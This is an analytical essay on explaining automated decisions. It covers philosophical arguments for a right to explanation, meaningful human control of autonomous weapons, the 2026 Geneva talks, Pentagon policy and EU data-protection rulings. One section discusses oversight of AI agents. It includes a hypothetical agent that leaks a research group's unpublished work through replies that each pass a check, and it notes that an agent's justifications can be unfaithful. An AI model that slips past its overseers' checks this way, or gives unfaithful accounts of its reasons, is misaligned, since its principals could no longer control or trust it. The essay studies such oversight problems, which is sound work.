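Putting Herbert in the loop is not enough, however. Under what philosophers call the epistemic condition, a person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the descriptions that matter. Someone who turns on a light and electrocutes her neighbour because of a fault she could not have foreseen is responsible for flicking the switch but not for the electrocution. If Herbert follows an accredited program's recommendation without knowing what lies behind it, he knows that he is rejecting April but cannot know that he is discriminating against her. If he learns that the program gave great weight to her university, hobbies and postcode, he may notice that the university is historically Black and suspect discrimination.

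Because this argument is about blame, it settles who must have the explanation and when, which the condition leaves open. Herbert must have it himself when he decides. An auditor who uncovers the bias six months later may help April get compensation but cannot make Herbert's original decision an informed one. Baum and colleagues' argument thus supports something close to the strong version, for the decisions where it applies. One difficulty is that if ignorance excuses Herbert, a manager who wants to avoid blame is better off without explanations. On their account, Herbert could still be indirectly responsible if his ignorance was his own fault, but with an accredited program it may not be.

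Baum and colleagues also argue that Herbert needs an explanation when he and the program disagree. He has put April among his top three candidates, for good but not conclusive reasons, and the program leaves her out. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation Herbert cannot tell which, so any choice he makes is arbitrary. They conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when Herbert and the program agree, and leaves him unable to decide responsibly when they disagree.

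The first half of the dilemma seems hasty. If a second doctor independently reaches the same diagnosis, the first has good reason to be more confident, even if the second doesn't explain her reasoning. Baum and colleagues concede that when Herbert and the program disagree, he can sometimes rely on its track record, though in hiring it is hard to establish who was right.

To resolve the disagreement, Herbert needs to know what role each fact played and how much weight it had. Suppose that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The program might treat the bribe as a reason against hiring April, or merely as a fact that cancels the credit she would otherwise get for a Yale degree. A counterfactual explanation, that the program would have recommended her if there had been no bribe, is true in both cases. Herbert could not learn from it which way the program treated the bribe, and he may agree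 with only one of them.

All this assumes that a program has reasons, but in the ordinary sense the lender's formula has only causes. Baum and colleagues use the word more loosely, for information that plays a certain role in determining the output, and do not require awareness. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend this usage in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, with an argument that starts from how well such systems work for us. In this sense, the new job was one of the model's reasons for refusing the loan, and access to a system's reasons means knowing which information affected the result and how. That makes the fourth step of the argument easier to accept, but it also means that a system can have "reasons" that justify nothing.

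### The argument from contestation

A person affected by a decision has her own interests in an explanation, regardless of what the official needs. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives the example of schoolteachers in Washington, D.C., whom the city dismissed on the basis of a model that evaluated their performance. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had been dismissed.

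Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to the rules. This includes having a say in what the rules are, planning ahead to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected afterwards. People need this ability most in institutions they cannot avoid and where others have power over them, such as courts and welfare offices. She holds that a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only a tolerable burden.

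One alternative to explanation is to give people evidence that something has gone wrong. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, took personality tests, and got none of the jobs. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most people would have complained on the same evidence. People can't know they have grounds for complaint unless they know why the employer considers a given feature relevant to the job.

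To limit the burden of explanation, she holds that people are owed the general rule, the main reasons for it, and information about what they can do to meet it, but not the history of every decision. Her best illustration is an Australian government program that looked for welfare overpayments by assuming that people earn their income evenly across the year. If a seasonal worker earned 26,000 dollars in 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, the method would assign her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which she was rightly claiming benefits. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing the details of how the program had handled their own case.

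This works because the rule was wrong. It helps less when the rule is fine but the lender has confused the applicant with her sister, who did miss a payment. The applicant then needs the middle version of the condition to find out that A was 1 in her own file.

There is also disagreement about who should receive the explanation. Robbins thinks that if the aim is to keep the decision under human control, it should go to the person using the system. A loan applicant who is told that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her usually cannot judge whether it was high enough to justify a refusal, whereas a credit specialist can. Vredenburgh accepts that people often cannot use explanations without help, and proposes providing free experts, much as welfare claimants have caseworkers. The applicant's difficulty therefore entitles her to help and does not justify withholding the explanation from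 her.

Some philosophers reject a right to explanation, or at least a general one. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging them by their outcomes instead. According to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations sometimes serve important purposes.

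The objection that explanations are unfeasible is weaker against Vredenburgh than against the strong version, because she asks only for high-level rules and accepts that these may be somewhat inaccurate for very complex systems. But she would rule out an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to understand how to conform to its rules when the stakes are high and the procedure imposes harms or distributes things they are entitled to. For benefits, such as a job that many people are competing for, she allows more abstract explanations.

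### Which decisions need an answer

Robbins disputes the first step of the argument from responsibility. He thinks a decision needs an explanation because of the harm it can do, whoever or whatever makes it, so it is a mistake to require AI to be explicable simply because it is AI. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, for example, but does not mind if she cannot say why she suddenly started to dance. He also mentions a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detects them 30 seconds faster on average than human operators and is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for the operators. Robbins argues that if the program misses a cardiac arrest, the patient is no worse off than she would have been without it.

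That last claim is doubtful. In a footnote, Robbins himself reports the worry that operators may assume there is no cardiac arrest when the program gives no alarm. A patient whom an attentive operator would have saved could then die because of the program. He also admits that it would be incredibly difficult to show that an algorithm carries no risk of harm.

Part of Robbins's criticism does not apply to Muller, because her condition concerned decisions and took account of risk. But she reserved high-risk decisions for people, so her condition applies to the less risky ones, where Robbins thinks explanations matter least. For decisions that do require an explanation, he would use only rules written by people, not machine learning.

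### Whether accuracy is answer enough

The second step is that answering for a decision means giving the reasons for it. A hospital might instead answer by pointing to the classifier's results. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, attributes this position to London, who argued in 2019 that doctors have often used treatments without a theory of why they work. London warned that if doctors prefer a less accurate system because they can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will undergo unnecessary tests.

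Robbins shows the limits of this answer with a comparison. Suppose the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient. Her record is a reason to let her operate, but nobody would accept it as a justification for leaving the sponge there. In the same way, a system's accuracy can justify using it without justifying a particular result. If a lender's model is right about 95% of 10,000 applicants, it is wrong about 500, and the accuracy figure does not help any of those 500 find out that they are among them.

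London's position is nevertheless strong in medicine. A patient knows nothing about the cells in her mole that could reveal a mistake in the diagnosis, so an explanation would give her little to contest. A loan applicant who is refused for missing a payment can dispute that reason if she knows she paid. Accuracy therefore seems a better substitute for reasons when the person affected has no information that could reveal a mistake.

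Buijsman tries to answer London by London's own standard, outcomes alone. He argues that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions when a person decides whether to follow its advice. He cites an experiment in which people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. When the system disagreed with them, they mostly kept their own answers.

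This is good evidence against relying on the system's accuracy alone, but weaker evidence for explanations. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual explanation methods have brought little or no improvement in such studies, although some explanations designed for a particular task have helped. The problem also disappears when the machine decides by itself, which is the situation that Muller's condition covers. Only Buijsman's second argument applies there, which is that people find it harder to challenge a decision when they do not know the reasoning behind it, and developers find it harder to prevent the same mistake from recurring. He accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results once these effects are counted, there is no reason to reject it on the basis of outcomes.

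Bias is a further difficulty for the appeal to accuracy. Krishnan, another critic whom Buijsman discusses, holds that people can detect discrimination from the distribution of outcomes, without any explanation. This can work well, and it is the only method that would work in Robbins's example of the moles. The program performs poorly on dark skin but does not use skin colour as a consideration, so no list of its considerations would reveal the problem. Baum and colleagues object that developers often have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, and that unfairness to a small group may not show up in the overall figures.

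### The standard for human beings

People seem to constantly give reasons to which they have no access. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. When people justify what they do, they talk about their beliefs and aims, not about what went on in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think justifications of algorithmic decisions should be of the same kind and need not describe the program's internal structure.

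Günther and Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard can be right, because algorithmic decisions require more transparency than human ones in some kinds of situations. One difference is scale. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the applications she handles, while a lender can apply the same faulty model to every applicant in the country.

Another difference is that giving a reason commits a person to it in later cases, even if she is mistaken about what originally moved her. But when an official invents a reason for a machine's output, that reason has no effect on the machine's later results. Buijsman adds that other people can judge an imperfect human explanation when deciding whether to agree, and he suspects that we explain important decisions because doing so improves them.

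The two sides disagree less than they seem to. None of the three versions requires anyone to describe a model's internal structure. The middle version requires the main factors in a decision, which are roughly what a loan officer would mention if she had made the decision herself. Zerilli's objection has more force against the strong version, because few people could list every factor that might have changed their own minds.

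### Decisions that do not rest on the system's reasons

The remaining step equates the reasons for a decision with the system's reasons. Robbins argues that people gain little from access to the system's reasons, because of what he calls a catch-22. An explanation helps a lender check a loan refusal only if someone already knows which considerations are acceptable. But if the lender knows that, it can write those considerations into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

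A person can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing the rule for weighing them, which weakens the argument. A lender may be sure that missed payments and new jobs are fair to consider, without knowing that they should add 20 and 10 points to an applicant's score, or that the combination should add another 30. It can learn those numbers from past loans. People can also recognise a bad reason, such as an applicant's height, without a complete list of good ones.

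Robbins's partial answer is that if a system finds a new consideration, researchers can test it and then write it into an ordinary program. This is easy with the lender's two inputs, and it does make the learned model unnecessary. With hundreds of inputs that affect one another, writing the rule down may be impossible, but an experienced officer might still be able to judge whether the three or four facts that decided a particular case were good grounds for refusing. Machine learning with explanations is useful in such cases. How many there are depends on whether the explanations are faithful, because an officer who approves three facts that did not decide the case has not checked the real grounds for the refusal.

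Buijsman would instead arrange the work so that the final decision does not rest on the system's reasons. In one of his examples, a system for suspected sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests but gives no diagnosis, and doctors then explain their diagnosis from the test results. In another, a health insurer lets a system approve claims automatically if they score high enough. An employee assesses all other claims without the system's help and can explain any rejection in her own words.

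A lender could copy the insurer by having a model grant loans and an officer decide the remaining applications without seeing the model's score. A person would then make every refusal. The lender would need to limit how much the officer can guess about the model's result, because if she knows that it approved no one in her pile, she may refuse them more readily. The model's result would then influence her decisions without her knowing the reasons for it. Buijsman's insurer tells its staff that these are complicated cases that need human attention, presumably to prevent this.

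His proposal also requires less than Muller's. He thinks it is enough for people to be able to explain rejections, because nobody contests an approval. Muller's condition would also bar a machine from granting a loan unless somebody could explain why. Few applicants will ask why they were approved, but one who later cannot repay the loan might.

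## Meaningful human control, in philosophy and in the law of weapons

Muller wanted a person who could explain a machine's reasons. The main demand in the debate on autonomous weapons has been that machines respond to human reasons, and that someone understands the machines well enough to answer for what they do. Philosophers and diplomats call this meaningful human control.

### Why "human control" needed an adjective

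The term "meaningful human control" has no single inventor, but Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. By 2014 it was a central theme of the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

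Almost every weapon is under some kind of human control. Even an autonomous weapon has a person who activates it before it selects and attacks a target. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), that person may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when or where. She decides whether to launch an attack but controls little else about it.

Having a person approve each attack does not necessarily give meaningful human control. Suppose a program proposes a target every ten seconds, and an operator who sees only a red square on a map presses "approve" or "reject". She can stop any of the 360 attacks proposed in an hour, so a human is in the loop, but she has no grounds for stopping one rather than another. In a statement to the CCW talks in Geneva, GCSP (2024), a Swiss centre for security policy, warned that oversight could be meaningful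 "only in name", making a weapon look lawful without working as a failsafe. GCSP asked for a person who understands the context and has the mental and physical capacity to question what the system suggests or does.

Human Rights Watch (2025) raised similar doubts about kill switches and limits set in advance. A kill switch helps only if the operator has time to use it. Limits, such as an area in which the weapon may attack, become less useful the earlier someone sets them, because a road that is empty when a soldier launches the weapon may be full of refugees an hour later. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and Human Rights Watch argues that a person has to weigh the two at the time of the attack.

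### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, proposed a general account of what makes control meaningful. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In Liu and Xu's summary of that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produces it recognises and responds to reasons, especially strong ones, and is her own.

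If a woman steals a bicycle but would have left it alone had she learned that its owner needed it to get to hospital, the mechanism behind her decision responds to reasons. If she had a compulsion so strong that nothing could have stopped her, the mechanism would not respond to reasons. If a hypnotist had planted the wish to steal, the mechanism might respond to reasons without being hers.

In a human being, the capacity to respond to reasons belongs to the person who is responsible, but when a machine has that capacity, the responsibility still lies with people. The Delft account therefore has two conditions. Tracking concerns how the system behaves, and tracing connects the system to a person.

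Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, define tracking as responsiveness to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They compare it to a thermometer, whose mercury tracks temperature because it moves when the temperature changes, but does not track humidity. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give a general test, which is that a system tracks a reason if and only if it would behave differently were the reason different.

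A navy might use an automatic gun to protect a ship against missiles, and want it never to fire at an airliner. If the gun checks each approaching object for the signal that airliners send, and holds its fire when it detects one, it tracks the navy's reason for sparing them. A gun that fires at anything fast and close does not track that reason, even if its record is perfect. It may never have hit an airliner only because none has come near it, and it would have fired at one carrying 200 passengers.

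Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or works with the system properly understands it, both technically and morally, and that what the system does and may cause can be traced back to her understanding. The ship's gun meets this condition if the officer who switches it on knows that it cannot recognise an airliner whose transmitter has failed, and appreciates what that could mean. In an example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, the condition fails because the person supervising an automated vehicle does not understand the traffic rules. She may know every detail of the software and still be unable to tell when the car is doing something wrong. Read literally, the condition also fails if an engineer understands only the technology and a lawyer only the law, because one person must have both kinds of understanding.

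The account leaves open whose reasons a system should track. Passengers on a passing airliner don't share a navy's reasons for firing, and a gun could respond perfectly to an order to shoot at everything. The word "moral" is presumably meant to exclude such cases, but people disagree about which reasons are moral and how much weight each should have.

### From philosophy to design

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues found the two conditions too abstract for engineers, and derived four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have:

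1. It has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and it stays within that domain.
2. The people and the AI agents in it have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the system and its context.
3. The responsibility that a person bears matches her ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI agents do and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

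The first property extends an idea from the car industry, where manufacturers specify the conditions, such as types of road and weather, under which automated driving works. A human driver is responsible outside those conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to specify where a system should operate as well as where it can, in the way that a person can use a hammer as a weapon but should use it for nails.

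They use two scenarios. In one, a car drives itself but requires the driver to stay alert and take over when it sounds an alarm. The car does not check whether she is alert, and the manufacturer's advertising emphasises how much the car can do alone. The third property looks doubtful here. The driver has formal authority over the car, but after an hour with nothing to do she may not be able to react in time, and she may have bought the car because she believed she would not need to.

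In the other scenario, a program scores job applicants from video interviews. It uses their facial expressions, words and tone of voice to estimate traits such as creativity, and it has learned from current employees' interviews and annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, but neither the employer nor the applicants ever learn how the program computes the scores. This arrangement fails the explanation condition, at least in its middle and strong versions. But under the first property, the employer must consider whether tone of voice should count in hiring at all, a question that no explanation of an individual score would answer.

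None of the four properties requires an explanation of each output. An explanation might help with the second or the fourth, but a designer could try to achieve them in other ways, such as training or clear rules about who approves what.

### The two conditions for AI agents

The 2026 paper by Baum, Kiener and colleagues adapts the Delft account to AI agents. Baum also co-wrote the argument about Herbert and the hiring program. In the paper's main example, an agent handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It answers routine messages, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, taking dozens of these actions an hour. Approving every action would leave her no reason to use an agent, but she would miss most of what she cares about if she looked only at overall figures.

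Baum and colleagues describe what she would miss using a distinction by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. Proximal reasons are close to a single action, such as a reason to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and more remote, such as the plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every pedestrian and junction and still ignore that plan. Similarly, the agent could write a journalist ten polite and accurate replies that might each pass a check but together reveal the group's unpublished work, breaching confidentiality.

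Baum and colleagues propose that the woman set out her rules, values and limits before the agent starts, and specify when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she would inspect the logs and the agent's justifications for its choices, and revise her instructions. On this view, tracking for agents mainly means tracking distal reasons, which the instructions make explicit enough for the agent to follow.

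They also rework the responsibility that tracing was supposed to secure. The woman has a duty to prepare the instructions properly, and if something goes wrong she must answer for it whether or not she is at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. This "strict moral answerability", as they call it, avoids a weakness in the 2022 argument, which let a manager escape blame by knowing less. Ignorance may still make the woman less blameworthy, but she must still answer for what went wrong.

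How well she can answer depends on the inspection. She can give her reasons for the instructions even if she cannot explain what the agent did with them, but to improve them she needs to know why the agent went wrong. If the agent's justification was plausible but unfaithful, she may correct the wrong rule. Baum and colleagues write that their scheme can fail at inspection, and also at specifying the instructions, translating them into a form the agent can use, and getting the agent to comply.

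### Control without explanation, and explanation without control

Tracking somewhat resembles the counterfactual explanations of loan refusals, since both concern what would have happened if something had been different. But tracking is a property of the system, and a gun that spares airliners has it even if nobody can say how the gun recognises them. Muller's explanation condition concerns what a person can say, and the reasons it covers are the machine's, whereas tracking concerns people's reasons.

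Tracing comes closer to the explanation condition, because it also requires a person to understand something. The *Statement on Box V* (2026) from Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, calls for users to have a "functional understanding" of weapons. A user with this understanding knows what a weapon can do, where it fails and what is likely to happen if she uses it, but she need not know why it picked one target rather than another.

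Suppose a navy adds a neural network to a ship's gun so that it can shoot down small drones. In tests, the network mistook one large bird in 200 for a drone. The officer in charge expects about 20 large birds an hour, or 80 in a four-hour watch, so she expects 80/200 = 0.4 mistaken shots per watch. She knows that the network performs badly in fog and switches it off when visibility drops. She uses it only in waters closed to other traffic, where a mistaken shot will not hit anyone. One afternoon the gun shoots a gull, and neither she nor the developers can say why the network mistook it for a drone.

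The case satisfies the tracing condition because the officer understands what the gun can do and what harm it might cause, and has arranged its use accordingly. It fails the middle version of the explanation condition, which requires a faithful account of the individual case. It may also fail the weak version if an error rate is not an explanation, as Robbins argued about the program for moles.

In the reverse case, a simple weapon flies over an area and dives at anything that emits a certain radar frequency. Its designers tested it against military radars in a desert, and its crew have a page of instructions. None of them knows that weather stations in the area use the same frequency, or has considered what else might use it. The weapon destroys a weather station and kills the two people inside. Anyone who has read the instructions can give a faithful explanation of why the weapon hit the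 station. But nobody involved understood what the weapon could do in that area, so tracing fails. The strong version of the explanation condition would have exposed this problem, because it requires an official to justify the attack in advance. Tracking fails too, because the weapon would have hit the station regardless of who was inside.

Tracing is more useful for preventing harm than after harm has happened, because someone has to understand the system before anyone uses it. If the drone gun did kill someone, it would be clear who had to answer for it, but the officer could tell the family only that such errors were rare. Tracing also allows the person who understands the system to be a designer far from the attack, which is unlikely to satisfy Human Rights Watch.

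Muller's own statement would not have allowed either weapon to choose a human target, because she reserved high-risk decisions for people.

### The complaint that the term is too vague

Robbins, who criticised demands for explicability in 2019, wrote about meaningful human control in 2024. According to Liu and Xu, he analysed the words "meaningful", "human" and "control" and found that the term lacks a universally accepted definition. The United States has objected that the term is subjective and ambiguous. Other bodies use other terms, and a text by the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) lists "significant control, effective control or appropriate levels of human judgement" as possible levels of control.

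"Meaningful human control" is vague enough that governments could claim to have it whether they require a soldier to confirm each target or program a class of targets months before a war and let the weapon find them. The European Society of International Law's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required* reports that Egypt asked whether the talks should concentrate on the people who operate the weapons. Other delegations worried that counting everyone's contribution, from the programmer's to the soldier's, would dilute responsibility.

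Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) had already offered a possible answer to Robbins's complaint. They treat the term as a placeholder, which negotiators can agree on before they agree on its content. That content must, among other things, make it possible to hold someone accountable and ensure that a moral agent, not an artificial one, makes decisions about life and physical integrity. Specifying it requires training and design that make human involvement good enough, and a decision about which forms of control to reserve for people. They consider that decision the more important of the two, because it concerns the last human contact with the weapon before it uses force.

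This argument supports the term as a starting point for talks. As a legal standard, the term would still leave each government to decide what it means, unless a treaty defined it. Tracking and tracing provide part of a definition, but a court would find it hard to apply a test as general as "the relevant moral reasons".

### The Geneva text of September 2026

A group of governmental experts has tried to settle within the CCW what human control requires. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), did not use the word "meaningful" but said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had asked whether this wording allows people to exercise control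 indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target.

The draft partly defined "context-appropriate". Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can carry out by itself. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. A human should assess the legal obligations. Testing and training should make sure that people understand the system's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. States should guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. These demands are similar to the tracing condition.

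The experts adopted a final, non-binding report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The report counts a weapon system as lethal and autonomous if it is "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target, with deadly results, without its operator intervening. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" makes this definition very broad. In a network of sensors and computers, a component might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack.

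A dispute about word order bore more directly on who chooses the target. The report's definition excludes a weapon if people have chosen a "specific group of targets" for it. The Red Cross, Pakistan and several other participants wanted "group of specific targets" instead, as a Korean participant recounts in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*. They feared that a profile such as people in khaki carrying long objects, which farmers with tools could fit, would count as a specific group. They lost, but according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded an understanding that the phrase means a group the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A system that picks its targets from a general class stays within the definition.

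The distinction also matters for explanation. An officer who has chosen a particular formation to attack can give her own reasons for attacking it. If she instead uses a weapon that searches for anything fitting a profile, she can give reasons only for the profile, and explaining why the weapon struck a particular vehicle requires explaining how the machine selected it.

States also disagreed over the word order in "human judgement and control". According to OhmyNews, the United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted "control and human judgment". Egypt objected that if control came first, a government might claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device. The new word order stayed, but Ireland and Norway obtained an extra sentence: "Regardless of how control is exercised, human beings need to exercise judgement" about the measures necessary to comply with the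 law, and carry them out in practice.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text in the last days of the talks. The table compares the two versions on the relevant points.

| | Draft of December 2025 | Final text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
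| Law that control must serve | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Understanding | People understand capabilities, limitations and likely effects | People can understand the use and likely effects |
| Explainability | No reference | No reference, after negotiators removed one |

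The December draft did not mention explainability, so the reference to it presumably entered a later draft before negotiators deleted it, along with references to predictability, reliability and traceability. Negotiators also cut a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays Washington Post reporting. The remaining text requires that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood" in different circumstances, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

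So the text requires something closer to justification, and does not require that a human be able to explain a target selection. Humanitarian law obliges an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. If software marks a truck and an officer confirms that it is carrying shells to the front, she can justify attacking it without knowing why the software marked it. But if the weapon finds the truck on its own, it may strike before anyone knows the truck is there. Any justification then has to rest on what the officer knew about the weapon and the area when she launched it.

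Governments disagree about how much even this wording changes. Turkey said before the adoption that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control. Russia said afterwards that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. They included 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority, but the CCW decides by consensus. The United States and Russia had long argued that existing law was enough, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

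The Review Conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, possibly as a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

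At the end of 2026, the general law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but the CCW has no protocol on them. Two powerful governments have just had explainability and the human review of targets removed. A future instrument could restore either, but any single government could block it by objecting.

### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate or when people should exercise it. A commander could judge in advance that an area contains only enemy vehicles and leave the choice among them to a weapon. The standard does not itself require her to explain that choice. President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, which the Pentagon had not released by late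 September, according to IANS.

The Pentagon also has six tenets for responsible AI from a 2021 memo, including verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, so it cannot show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a system in use, the understanding that tracing requires can go out of date without anyone noticing.

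Early in 2026 Anthropic, which supplies the Claude models to the US government, came into conflict with the Pentagon over how they could be used. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. On weapons, Anthropic argued mainly that present AI models were not reliable enough. Unlike Muller's objection, this one would be met by a sufficiently reliable model even if nobody could explain the model's choices.

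Despite the refusal, the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS. That is about one every minute and a half, though many people may have checked them in parallel. If officers approved each strike, the chatbot was not an autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition. But an explanation would still be useful to an officer who has to approve a target, because she can reject it. Without an explanation, she needs other intelligence about the target and enough time to read it.

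## The duty to explain automated decisions in EU and French law

Several European rules for civilian life require someone to explain what an automated system did, whereas governments in Geneva removed explainability from their text on weapons. The European rules differ in who must explain, to whom, and how much. A French ruling of June 2018 on decisions by public authorities comes closest to Muller's explanation condition.

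### The argument over a right to explanation

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person can ask a "controller", the body that decides why and how to process her data, whether it makes automated decisions about her. If it does, it must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for her. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information even if she does not ask. The duty covers at least fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

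Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The word "explanation" comes from recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rights. Recital 71, which the CJEU quotes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under the recital, the applicant should be able to have a person step in, put her point of view, obtain an explanation of the decision, and challenge it. Article 22(3), which is binding, includes all of these except the explanation.

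In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not. They argued that legislators had deliberately left such a right out of Article 22, and that the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" refers to how a system works in general, which a controller can describe before the system makes any decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected that information is "meaningful" only if it helps a person use her other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

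On the first reading of "logic", the lender with the risk score could tell all its applicants that it scores them on missed payments and time in their job, but on Selbst and Powles's reading, the refused applicant could find out why she in particular scored 70.

The SCHUFA judgment of 2023 left open how much information Article 15(1)(h) requires, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

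### A refused phone contract

The CJEU answered that question on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian data protection authority ordered it to tell her more, and in 2019 a federal court agreed that she had not received enough information to understand the score. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty, even though it had told her nothing more.

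The information CK did receive was hard to reconcile with what had happened to her. It suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her a contract that cost less than many people spend on coffee. CK went to court again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list contained:

- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
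- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example an age band

The expert also wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result in their own case. This followed the *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024). The Court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles do, that the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions could not fully protect people who did not understand the reasons for a decision before contesting it.

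The controller therefore has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. CK could have received everything on the expert's list and still lacked the explanation she was entitled to.

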